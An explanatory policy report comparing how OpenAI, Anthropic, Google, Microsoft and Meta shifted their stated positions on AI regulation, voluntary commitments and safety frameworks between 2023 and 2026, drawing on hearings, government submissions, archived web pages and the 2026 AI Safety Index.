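Committees choose their witnesses, which affects what the witnesses discuss. In 2023 Altman testified alongside Marcus, a critic who wanted a safety review before any wide release and who prompted Altman to say what his worst fear was. In 2025 his fellow witnesses were all industry executives. Lima-Strong saw a "notable shift in posture" from Altman and others at that hearing. Fortune (2025) called Altman's testimony "worlds away" from his first appearance, but added that the 2025 hearing was all about the geopolitical race.

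The senators' positions also changed. In 2023 Graham, a Republican, proposed licences himself and got Altman to agree. In 2025 the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee treated prior approval as a European mistake, and a leading Democrat assured him that nobody wanted it. Part of this difference comes from comparing different committees, since the Judiciary hearing focused on harms and legal liability, while Commerce called its hearing to discuss winning the AI race.

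Answers that did not suit Cruz, the chairman, deserve the most weight. Cruz had warned that "standards" was often a code word for regulations, but Smith later insisted that the United States needed some model of its own to show other countries. That is fairly good evidence of what Microsoft wanted. Altman's answer of "disastrous" is weaker evidence on its own, because Cruz had practically given him the answer. Altman's doubts about NIST are more informative, since the other three witnesses readily said yes.

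The sample is also very small, with three companies appearing twice each across five hearings. Google, Meta and xAI testified at none of them, so these hearings cannot show how far the whole industry moved. Anthropic's two appearances had different speakers and were before different committees, so even a modest difference in emphasis between them is hard to interpret.

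## Written submissions to the US government in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, which sent no witness to the five hearings, each answered a written request for comments in 2023 and another in 2025. The two requests covered different subjects. The first came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), NTIA asked for ideas on how audits, assessments and certifications could show that an AI system deserves trust. NTIA (2023) reports that it received roughly 1,447 comments.

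The second request, made in February 2025 for the AI Action Plan, was about keeping America dominant in AI. The law firm Mintz (2025) describes it as open-ended but notes that its topics included data centres, chips, open-source development and procurement. Companies therefore had reason to write about audits in 2023 and power supplies in 2025.

### The 2023 comments

Most of OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) describes the company's own practices, such as red teaming and the documents it publishes with new systems. Near the end, OpenAI supports "registration and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models.

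Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) is more demanding. Anthropic asked the government to:

- require outside red teaming before a developer releases an advanced system;
- require companies to disclose how they evaluate their models and what they find;
- keep a confidential register of large training runs, which developers would have to join before training began;
- set a risk threshold and halt the deployment of any model that crossed it without adequate safeguards.

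For the register, Anthropic suggested a provisional cutoff of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure that Biden's order used four months later.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability* lists six recommendations from Microsoft, including a registry of high-risk systems and licences for foundation models (large models that others build products on) and the companies that supply the infrastructure. Microsoft (2023) confirmed in a list of commitments published in July that it backed licences for "highly capable models".

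Google wanted existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors with guidance from NIST, "rather than a 'Department of AI'", as Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* quotes it. According to Torres, in *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*, Google's 33-page comment suggested that businesses using high-risk systems should document them and undergo independent risk assessments.

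The Washington Examiner also reported that OpenAI called for a new national agency. Altman, its chief executive, had called for one in the Senate four weeks earlier, but OpenAI's comment to NTIA names no agency. The company's written request was therefore vaguer than his spoken one.

Neither Search Engine Journal nor Torres describes a 2023 comment from Meta. The closest substitute is a comment on open models that Meta (2024) sent to NTIA in March, while Biden was still president.

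### The 2025 submissions

Mintz reported that, as of 21 March 2025, the government had received 8,755 comments on the Action Plan but had published none of them, so early coverage depended on what companies chose to release. In April, the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 comments.

OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic (2025) published their full submissions on their own websites. Google summarised its submission in a blog post, and the full text, *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), is 12 pages long. Meta gave its submission to a reporter, who quotes it in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. That article does not discuss submissions from Microsoft or xAI. Microsoft's requests are taken from a short Axios summary, and the comparison does not include xAI.

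In the table, "unclear" means that press accounts of a filing leave the matter open. The company may well have made a request.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Override state rules on frontier model security | No request | Override state laws that affect frontier models | Unclear | Unclear |
| Testing | Voluntary partnership with government | Build government capacity; require tests if evidence shows critical risk | Voluntary federal evaluations | Unclear | Support for NIST |
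| Liability | Protection for companies that join the partnership | No request | None for developers when customers misuse a model | Unclear | Unclear |
| Copyright | Training is fair use | No request | Training is fair use | Executive order declaring training fair use | Unclear |
| Export controls | Looser for more friendly countries, strict for China | Tighter | Lighter burden on US cloud companies | None on open models | Unclear |
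| Energy | New transmission lines, faster permits, public finance | 50 more gigawatts by 2027, faster permits | Faster permits, better grid planning | Unclear | Faster permits, stronger grid |
| Government adoption | Faster security approval and purchasing | AI in every suitable federal workflow | Faster purchasing from several suppliers | Use of open models | Unclear |

"Fair use" is the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* reports that Meta wanted Trump to settle the question of fair use by executive order.

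The companies disagreed most about chip exports. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 had sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips. OpenAI wanted to move more countries into the top tier and drop the limits on how much computing power they could buy. Anthropic wanted to restrict an additional chip, Nvidia's H20, and lower the limit on orders that middle-tier countries could place without review. Google thought the rule might do more harm than good.

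All three companies asked the government to buy and use more AI. Anthropic's request was perhaps the most sweeping. It asked the administration to find every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to that work.

Anthropic did not address copyright in its own submission, but it belongs to a coalition that did. AI Progress (2025), whose members also include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, sent a submission on 14 March. It asked policymakers to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use, and to stop governments from forcing companies to disclose their datasets. It also urged them to resist "undue regulatory burdens" from federal and state legislation.

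Anthropic's membership in the coalition doesn't prove that it approved every sentence, and the coalition did not ask Congress to override state laws. But copyright is the coalition's main subject, so a coder who recorded Anthropic as neutral on it would almost certainly be wrong. Companies can also make safety requests through a joint body. *FMF Response* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, deals with managing national security and public safety risks.

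The next table traces the main 2023 requests. Meta is absent because it has no 2023 comment to compare.

| Company | Request in 2023 | Position in March 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences for the most capable future models | Voluntary partnership | Replaced by a weaker request |
| OpenAI | Registration of some training runs | Companies inform the government if they choose | Weakened |
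| Anthropic | Compulsory outside red teaming before release | Compulsory testing if evidence shows critical risk | Weakened |
| Anthropic | Compulsory disclosure of evaluations | Government should encourage disclosure | Weakened |
| Anthropic | Register of large training runs | No request | Vanished |
| Anthropic | Government work on better evaluations | The same, for national security risks | Survived, but narrower |
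| Google | Existing sector regulators, guided by NIST | Existing sector rules, with NIST standards | Survived |
| Google | Independent assessments of high-risk systems | Voluntary evaluations of major risks | Probably weakened |
| Microsoft | Licences for foundation models | Unclear | Unclear, though Smith opposed preapproval in May |

### OpenAI's bargain with the federal government

OpenAI worded its 2023 support for licensing cautiously. It supported "the development of" licensing requirements, and it said that developers "could be required" to hold a licence before creating a model likely to surpass those "previously shown to be safe". Licence holders might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art safeguards. OpenAI also said that licensing the companies that supply computing power could help with enforcement. It compared AI licensing to the licensing common in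 air travel, drug manufacturing and banking.

"Could" ranks low on Zhu's scale of binding language, but the request still specified an actor, an action and a trigger. It also rested on the empirical claim that future models might threaten public safety.

In the first section of its 2025 submission, "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate", OpenAI proposes a "purely voluntary" arrangement in which companies would give the federal government information and access to their models. In return, they would get classified intelligence on threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from liability, including relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI gives California's vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such a rule. The Commerce Department would oversee the arrangement, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, the department's body for testing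 AI models.

It is uncertain how much state law OpenAI wanted to override. It complained of 781 AI-related state bills, a count that covers far more than frontier models, but it specified relief only from rules on frontier model security. Insurance Journal (2025) reported the proposal more broadly, as relief from state rules for AI companies "big and small" in exchange for voluntary access to their models.

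OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its submission that preemption of existing or future state laws "will require an act of Congress". The White House could lobby Congress, or attach conditions to federal money as its July plan later proposed, but it could not grant OpenAI's request by canceling state laws on its own authority. The government could set up the voluntary partnership at once, but relief from state laws, the other half of the bargain, had to wait for legislation, which could take years.

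The best argument for the proposal is that the federal government has classified intelligence about weapons and foreign spies that state regulators lack, and that a company can share more with one expert office than with fifty. But the proposal would remove state rules on the most powerful models without replacing them with a federal rule. OpenAI lists no duties that a participating company would have to meet. Elsewhere in the submission, it endorses holding developers "accountable" if they break technical standards, but doesn't say who would do this.

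OpenAI may still have favoured licences, but it had room to mention them. Its submission used all 15 pages allowed and included a history of human progress that starts with foot travel. OpenAI also still supported some compulsory rules. It wanted bans on Huawei's AI chips and suggested "requiring AI companies" to give computing power to public universities.

OpenAI's change on training runs is fairly clear. In 2023 it thought developers might have to tell the government about them, and in 2025 it wanted the government to rely on information companies volunteered. OpenAI never explicitly said it had changed its position on licensing, but a voluntary scheme is hard to reconcile with requiring permission to build certain models.

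### Google and liability for misuse

On liability, Google wrote in its submission, "Nor should developers bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users." It argued that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's life should be responsible for that step, and that a developer often cannot see what a deployer, the business that builds a product on the developer's model, does with it. Google therefore wanted deployers to manage and monitor the risks of their own products, and developers to give them the documentation they need.

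Google's conclusion goes further than its argument supports. A developer controls how it trains a model and whether it tests the model before release. If it skips the tests and a customer then uses the model to do harm, both have contributed, and Google's own principle would hold the developer responsible for its part. Google's sentence about misuse makes no exception for this case. Platformer gives the example of someone who uses a future version of Gemini, Google's model, to create a new pathogen.

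Google could reasonably reply that the passage covers only new legal obligations for high-risk systems and that ordinary negligence law would still apply, since the paragraph opens by discussing what governments should do if they impose such obligations. But the paragraph also mentions "any associated liability", so a court or legislator could easily read it more broadly.

Google's claim that developers lack visibility is much stronger for models with published weights, which anyone can run in private, than for models that run on the developer's own servers, where the developer can watch for abuse. In its 2023 comment, OpenAI said that it used reviewers and automated systems to detect misuse and that it suspended or banned offenders.

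Google held this position before the second Trump administration. In a comment to NTIA on open models, Google (2024) wrote that "upstream developers" cannot verify how others end up using their models. The 2025 submission is therefore weak evidence of a shift on liability, though in it Google applies the argument well beyond open models.

Anthropic took a milder position on liability in 2023. It objected to making developers "solely responsible" for all harms, and wanted to divide liability among developers, deployers and users according to who had customised the model and how it was used. It also suggested that carefully designed penalties could push companies to look for their models' weaknesses and disclose them. Its 2025 submission doesn't discuss liability.

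### Anthropic's request for government testing

The first recommendation in Anthropic's 2025 submission is testing. Anthropic wanted the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, which had signed testing agreements with it and other companies. It also wanted NIST to design national security evaluations with the intelligence and defence agencies, and wanted the government to acquire the classified computers and expert staff to run them.

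All of these tasks fall to the government. Anthropic wrote that developers like itself "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if there is evidence that AI systems pose them, but that the government must first be able to gather and weigh that evidence.

In 2023, Anthropic asked for outside red teaming to be a condition of release. It wanted the requirement delayed until good outside testing existed, because nearly everyone with the necessary skill worked inside the AI companies. In 2025, it again wanted testing capacity to exist before testing became compulsory, but it added another condition, evidence of a critical risk, without specifying who would decide when the evidence was sufficient. The 2025 request is therefore weaker than the 2023 one, though still stronger than OpenAI's and Google's voluntary arrangements.

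By Anthropic's own account, the extra condition might soon be met. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development, and it expected AI on the level of Nobel Prize winners as soon as late 2026. Anthropic therefore had reason to ask for compulsory testing immediately, but it probably judged that an administration that had just revoked a reporting requirement would not impose a requirement to test.

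The range of risks in Anthropic's submissions changed more than the use of national security language. The 2023 comment discussed tests for social bias, deception and models that act autonomously, while the 2025 submission concentrated on biological weapons and cyberattacks. It addressed autonomy mainly in a proposed study of how to keep "highly agentic models" secure and under control. Platformer interprets the national security language as a way to raise AI risk indirectly with officials who didn't want to hear about safety. There is probably some truth in that, but Anthropic had also told the Biden administration that new models could raise national security concerns.

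### Separating the answer from the question

Companies gave different answers to the same request, and its wording cannot explain those differences. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft favoured licences, while Google did not want a new regulator. In 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the federal government to override state laws, and Anthropic did not. The three companies with full 2025 submissions also changed their positions by different amounts, which would not have happened if the questions had dictated the answers. OpenAI changed its position a lot, Anthropic changed its position somewhat, and Google, which had the least to retract, stayed fairly close to its 2023 position.

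A company's statement is also more informative when the request gave it no particular reason to make that statement, or some reason not to. NTIA's request was less one-sided than its title suggests. NTIA asked whether any accountability mechanisms "unduly impact AI innovation and the competitiveness of U.S. developers", a question Anthropic reprinted in its reply. Anthropic responded by warning against putting all liability on developers and against a patchwork of competing certifications. OpenAI had the same opportunity to object and still supported licensing, which makes its support in 2023 more credible than if NTIA had asked only about risk.

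Phrases in the 2025 documents that repeat the government's language deserve very little weight, because any competent lobbyist would have included them. OpenAI began with a quotation from Trump's executive order, Google borrowed Vance's image of catching "lightning in a bottle", and Anthropic supported American "dominance" in its first sentence.

Requests that did nothing to please the White House are better evidence of what the companies themselves wanted. Anthropic took a small risk by asking to keep the AI Safety Institute, which Platformer reported the administration was "gutting" at the time. Google spent much of a page on the procedure for challenging bad patents. It also asked officials to "mandate" open data standards for government cloud services, a compulsory rule that would help it win business from established suppliers.

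Documents written for other occasions also help check whether companies tailored their submissions to the request. OpenAI said its proposals came from its *Economic Blueprint*, a policy paper it had already published, except on copyright, where the proposals updated the paper. It therefore did not make them up to suit the request. Meta had argued under Biden that open-source AI served the national interest, so only the emphasis on beating China may be new in its 2025 submission. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* still called for strict export controls and transparency standards after the plan was published, when nobody was collecting comments on it.

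The difference between the requests probably explains most of the new material on energy, chips and government purchasing. It does not explain why OpenAI replaced licensing with a voluntary scheme, because the 2025 request allowed comments on risk and governance, and Anthropic used it to bring up compulsory testing. The government's known hostility to regulation is a better explanation, but it would have mattered whatever the request said.

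OSTP narrowed the question further in September 2025, when it asked for priorities for "regulatory reform" to promote AI (Federal Register). Answers to such a notice will naturally list burdens and reveal almost nothing about which rules a company would accept. They are also easy to misread. In its October reply, OpenAI (2025) welcomed a federal move to streamline "state-by-state processes" for building energy infrastructure, a phrase that a search for complaints about state regulation would probably pick up.

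## Voluntary commitments: what was removed, rewritten or kept

A voluntary commitment tells the public what a company will do itself, while a submission tells the government what the company wants it to do. No signatory is known to have formally withdrawn from the White House commitments of July 2023. The clearest retreats were in other documents, where companies dropped bans on military uses and promises to stop developing dangerous models.

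### The eight commitments of July 2023

The White House text lists eight promises. Each company that signed would:

1. test new models with red teams from inside and outside the company, for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from its own staff;
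4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what each significant new model can do, where it fails and how people should use it;
7. prioritise research on societal risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

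Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company published a report with a new model, but the seventh commitment binds companies only "generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy, which almost any large company could say it already does. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that some commitments called for outside oversight but did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

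The scope was narrow too. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments have covered nearly every flagship model since. If it means the time of each release, a company that stays slightly behind its rivals may never release a covered model. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version for later signatories, avoided this problem by comparing each new model with the same company's best existing one.

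*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* points out that Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not cancel the commitments. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation replaced them. The revocation removed the closest federal equivalent to such regulation, so by their own terms the commitments mattered more after January 2025.

### The text that disappeared from Anthropic's website

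Anthropic once had probably the best public record of its own promises. MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* counted 72 of them, made over 16 months. The record, a web page dated 19 November 2024 (Anthropic, 2024), grouped the promises by subject and described what the company was doing about each group. The compliance study recommended it as a model for other companies.

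Around the start of March 2025, the White House commitments disappeared from Anthropic's "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" page, which Anthropic had also renamed "Transparency Hub". The Midas Project, which Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* describes as a watchdog nonprofit, posted about the removal on X. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that the missing text included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to do research on bias and discrimination. The page still included Anthropic's Biden-era commitments on AI-generated sexual abuse images.

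Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who testified to the House that June, replied to the thread. He wrote that the removal "isn't a change in substance", that Anthropic was working on a fix, and that "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments". People of Color in Tech inferred from this that the removal was unintentional. That is a reasonable guess, since Clark mentioned a fix, but he didn't say so in the quoted words. A company that had removed the text on purpose could also say that nothing of substance had changed.

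The fix is hard to find on the page today. Anthropic last updated the page on 23 July 2026, and most headings have a list of "Related Commitments", including a code of conduct from the G7 countries, the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and newer ones such as the Trusted Tech Alliance. None of these lists includes the July 2023 White House commitments, which Anthropic connected to its risk assessments in late 2024, according to the compliance study. They may still appear in a separate "List of Voluntary Commitments" at the end of the page, but a plain text capture of Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* contains that heading without its entries.

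Anthropic's position probably did not change. Clark publicly reaffirmed the commitments within days, and none of the six fields of the promise changed. On its current page, Anthropic also says it still does most of the promised work, including outside testing, rewards for people who report flaws, published reports on new models and research on discriminatory outputs, although it has dropped the label.

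The removal still made Anthropic less accountable for these commitments, even if it kept following every one of them. Readers could use the old page to look up what Anthropic had done about a promise to the White House. A reply on X is much harder to find, and readers who don't know that a promise exists can't complain when a company breaks it.

### How to compare archived pages

A watchdog, or anyone with a free afternoon, can check for removals of this kind in five steps.

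1. Collect old copies of the page. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated snapshots of many websites, and some companies keep archives of their own.
2. Strip out menus and code, then run a program that compares two versions and marks every line that someone added or deleted.
3. Find the last snapshot with the text and the first one without it. The change happened between those two dates.
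4. Search the rest of the site, including linked PDFs, for the missing sentences. If they turn up elsewhere, the company has moved them.
5. Read the changed sentences in context, look for an announcement, and ask the company.

The third step often gives a vague answer. Anthropic's own copies include the one from 19 November 2024 and one dated 28 August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). With only these two, a reader could date a change only to a 282-day period, which includes the inauguration, the deadline for AI Action Plan submissions and the release of the plan itself. News coverage from 6 March narrows the period to 107 days. Arguing that a political event caused a deletion requires snapshots from just before and just after it.

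Redesigns are the most common cause of false alarms about removed text. In July 2026 the tracking service ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that Anthropic had removed a sentence about its mission, which described it as an AI safety company, from its privacy policy. A hasty reader could have reported this as a significant change, but a fuller ConductAtlas record shows that Anthropic had put the same sentence back in the document's header. Pages that load some of their text only when a reader clicks also cause false alarms, because an archive may save the page without that text.

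Comparing snapshots can also miss real changes, such as when a company deletes a sentence and restores it before the next snapshot. Searching for a familiar phrase can mislead too. Someone who searched Anthropic's current page for "White House" would find it twice, once in the commitments on sexual abuse images and once in a pledge on AI education, and might wrongly conclude that the page lists the 2023 commitments under its headings.

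The number of changed words is also a poor guide to importance. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* documents a 2025 change that let Anthropic train on users' chats unless they refused, where it had previously needed their agreement. A change like this can take only a small edit, while a redesign can alter every line of a page without changing any promise. A company can also stop keeping a promise but leave it online for years, and comparing versions of the page won't reveal this.

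### Deleted bans on weapons and military use

OpenAI and Google made deletions that are much harder to explain as routine editing. In January 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from the forbidden uses in its usage policy but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, objected in the institute's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for Military and Warfare* that the remaining language was vague and left it unclear how OpenAI would enforce it.

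Google went further in February 2025, when it removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue. The list had been there since 2018 and included weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law, which set a standard for how Google works but do not ban any type of product.

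Both companies later acted as though the old bans were gone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026 and pursued defence partnerships. When a company deletes a ban and then does what the ban forbade, it is fairly safe to call the deletion a change of position.

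But these deletions are weak evidence of companies' views on regulation, because a company can sell to the armed forces and still want Congress to require safety tests. OpenAI also made its change a year before Trump took office, so the new administration cannot have caused it. Counting the military deletions as "abandoned safety promises" would make the 2025 change look larger and more sudden than it was.

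### Did the companies keep the White House commitments?

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani tried to answer this in the compliance study, published in August 2025. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the commitments' own wording. The third commitment, for example, became three items: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its model weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. They then searched for evidence that each of the 16 signatories (Apple had joined in July 2024) satisfied each item, counting only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024.

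The average score was 53%, and the range was wide. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The five frontier companies that signed all did better than average:

| Company | Score | Items satisfied, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 25 |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 24 |
| Google | 76.7% | 23 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 22 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 20 |

The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero. The study reports an average of 17% for this area in its abstract but 22.9% in its results. The lower figure must be correct. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three items. Google and Amazon, the only other companies to score above zero, scored lower than those three, so they satisfied one item each. The total is therefore 8 out of a possible 48 points, or 16.7%.

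Rewards for outsiders who report flaws came next, at 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the AI Safety Institute. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

Companies scored best on watermarking, with an average of 92.2%, but many received those points automatically because they made no audio or image models. Anthropic, whose models produce text, received all four watermarking points this way. Without them, its overall score would be 20 out of 26, or 77%. The eight companies that did make audio or image models averaged 83.9% on watermarking, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

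The scores measure what companies disclosed, which is at best a rough guide to what they did, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only the sixth commitment requires companies to publish anything, so a company could guard its model weights extremely well, say nothing about it and score zero. It might have a good reason for its silence, because a detailed public description of its defences would help a thief. Some signatories mostly don't develop models and had few weights to protect.

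A high score can also mislead. The scorers gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child safety organisations, although, according to the study, end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scorers were stricter about claims without evidence. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the scorers did not count publications as sharing.

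The study can't show whether companies changed course in 2025, because its evidence ends three weeks before Trump's inauguration. Finding out whether compliance fell would require scoring the same 30 items again with evidence from 2025 or later. The study also can't show that the commitments caused any of the behaviour it found. For instance, every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies like to advertise those anyway.

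### Rewritten safety frameworks

Companies' own safety frameworks are more specific than the White House commitments. The most demanding promise in them is that the company won't release a model, or won't continue to develop it, if the safeguards aren't ready. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made their promises depend partly on what their competitors do.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to say that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

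Of the six fields, OpenAI changed the trigger and weakened the binding force. The promise still depends on what OpenAI's model can do, but it now also depends on what the least careful company in the market does, which OpenAI doesn't control. OpenAI can argue that withholding a dangerous capability protects nobody if it is already available elsewhere. This argument is sensible for a single capability that is available to everyone, but weaker for safeguards in general, because a second unprotected model gives criminals another option, and probably a better one if OpenAI's model is more capable. OpenAI's condition about overall risk addresses this problem, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met.

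Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy several times since September 2023. The original sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with increasingly strict safeguards, and Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, pointed out that the policy still had no full definition of level 4.

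An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 text was outdated and that the company had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. Anthropic's main list of revisions omitted the dropped promise, but a marked-up PDF linked from the same page included it. Anthropic later added that its current policy sets capability thresholds for level 4. However, the current policy lacks the "warning sign evaluations" that the original promise also covered, which are tests that show when a model is getting close to a threshold.

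Anthropic has a technical defence. It applied level 3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed them, so the old promise may never have required it to act. But Anthropic had still weakened the promise, and only someone who read the marked-up PDFs would have noticed. It made the revision before the 2024 election, so this is another change that Trump's return does not explain well.

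The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic narrowed its 2023 commitment to delay development that might be dangerous. It now promises a delay only when it thinks it is well ahead of its rivals, according to a syndicated report on ArcaMax. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that "Risk Reports" and "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" replaced the old tripwires. Anthropic publishes the Risk Reports every three to six months and has outsiders review them. It now describes its commitments as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, according to a news report reposted by The Greek Courier (2026).

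One reason Anthropic gave was that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks the company had hoped for. Another was that the federal government had come to prioritise competitiveness and growth, and had made little progress on safety. Anthropic's main argument was that if it stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research.

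This argument has some force, because if five companies race and the most careful one drops out, the other four will still build the technology. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is only useful when pausing would hurt the company. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, warned in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. Anthropic's exception is also very broad, since a company in a close race might lack a significant lead for years.

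The change weakened what Anthropic promises to do, but it is much less useful as evidence of what Anthropic wants from governments. A company that believes it can't safely pause alone has a good reason to want a law that also binds its rivals, and Anthropic's new policy separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Legal duties have also replaced some voluntary commitments. In December 2025 Anthropic published a second framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier models, and it cannot abandon that framework at will.

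### The July 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approach danger thresholds. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The index did not grade Microsoft.

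The finding is better supported for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose old and new policies anyone can compare, than for Google DeepMind and Meta. For the latter two, the index's discussion of its results relies on one reviewer's judgement and doesn't quote the wording that changed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to check the institute's interpretations, though the wording of the old policies doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinions.

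The same companies also made their frameworks more thorough. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and the risks of using models inside the company. Meta added provisions on loss of control, and Anthropic committed to third-party audits. Zhu's label for such cases, "weakened but mixed", fits these companies because they now examine more dangers but promise less about how they will respond to them. xAI had less to retract, since its framework includes thresholds but the reviewers found no procedure for deciding about release when a model crosses one.

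In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each wanted a pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. The proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Anthropic could have kept its 2023 promise to pause without the agreement of governments or rivals, which the 2026 proposals require.

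## What company leaders have said about catastrophic risk since 2023

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman first testified to the Senate and before Musk announced xAI, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the signatories, along with executives from Microsoft and Google "but notably not Meta".

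In the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers said that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. They wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns. They confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

The statement asked for no specific policy and fills almost none of the six fields of a policy request. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for guardrails and new institutions in the press release, but the signatories had endorsed only the sentence that DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) described as the statement "in its entirety". A leader who signed in 2023 and opposed licensing in 2025 therefore did not contradict the statement. It also gives no probability, so people who put the chance of extinction at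 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

### Altman's warnings and requests

Altman had made a much more specific proposal eight days earlier. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would inspect, audit and test any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict its deployment. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grew each year.

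In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Altman wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away. The main harm he discussed was disruption to jobs, and he mainly asked for more chips and energy. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that the world should solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people want, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He did not ask for an international authority in either essay.

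Altman kept a milder version of his warning but stopped repeating his request for an international inspectorate. These were optimistic essays for general readers, so the omission doesn't prove that he had rejected the idea. But if he expected superintelligence soon and still thought it needed an inspectorate, he had good reason to mention one.

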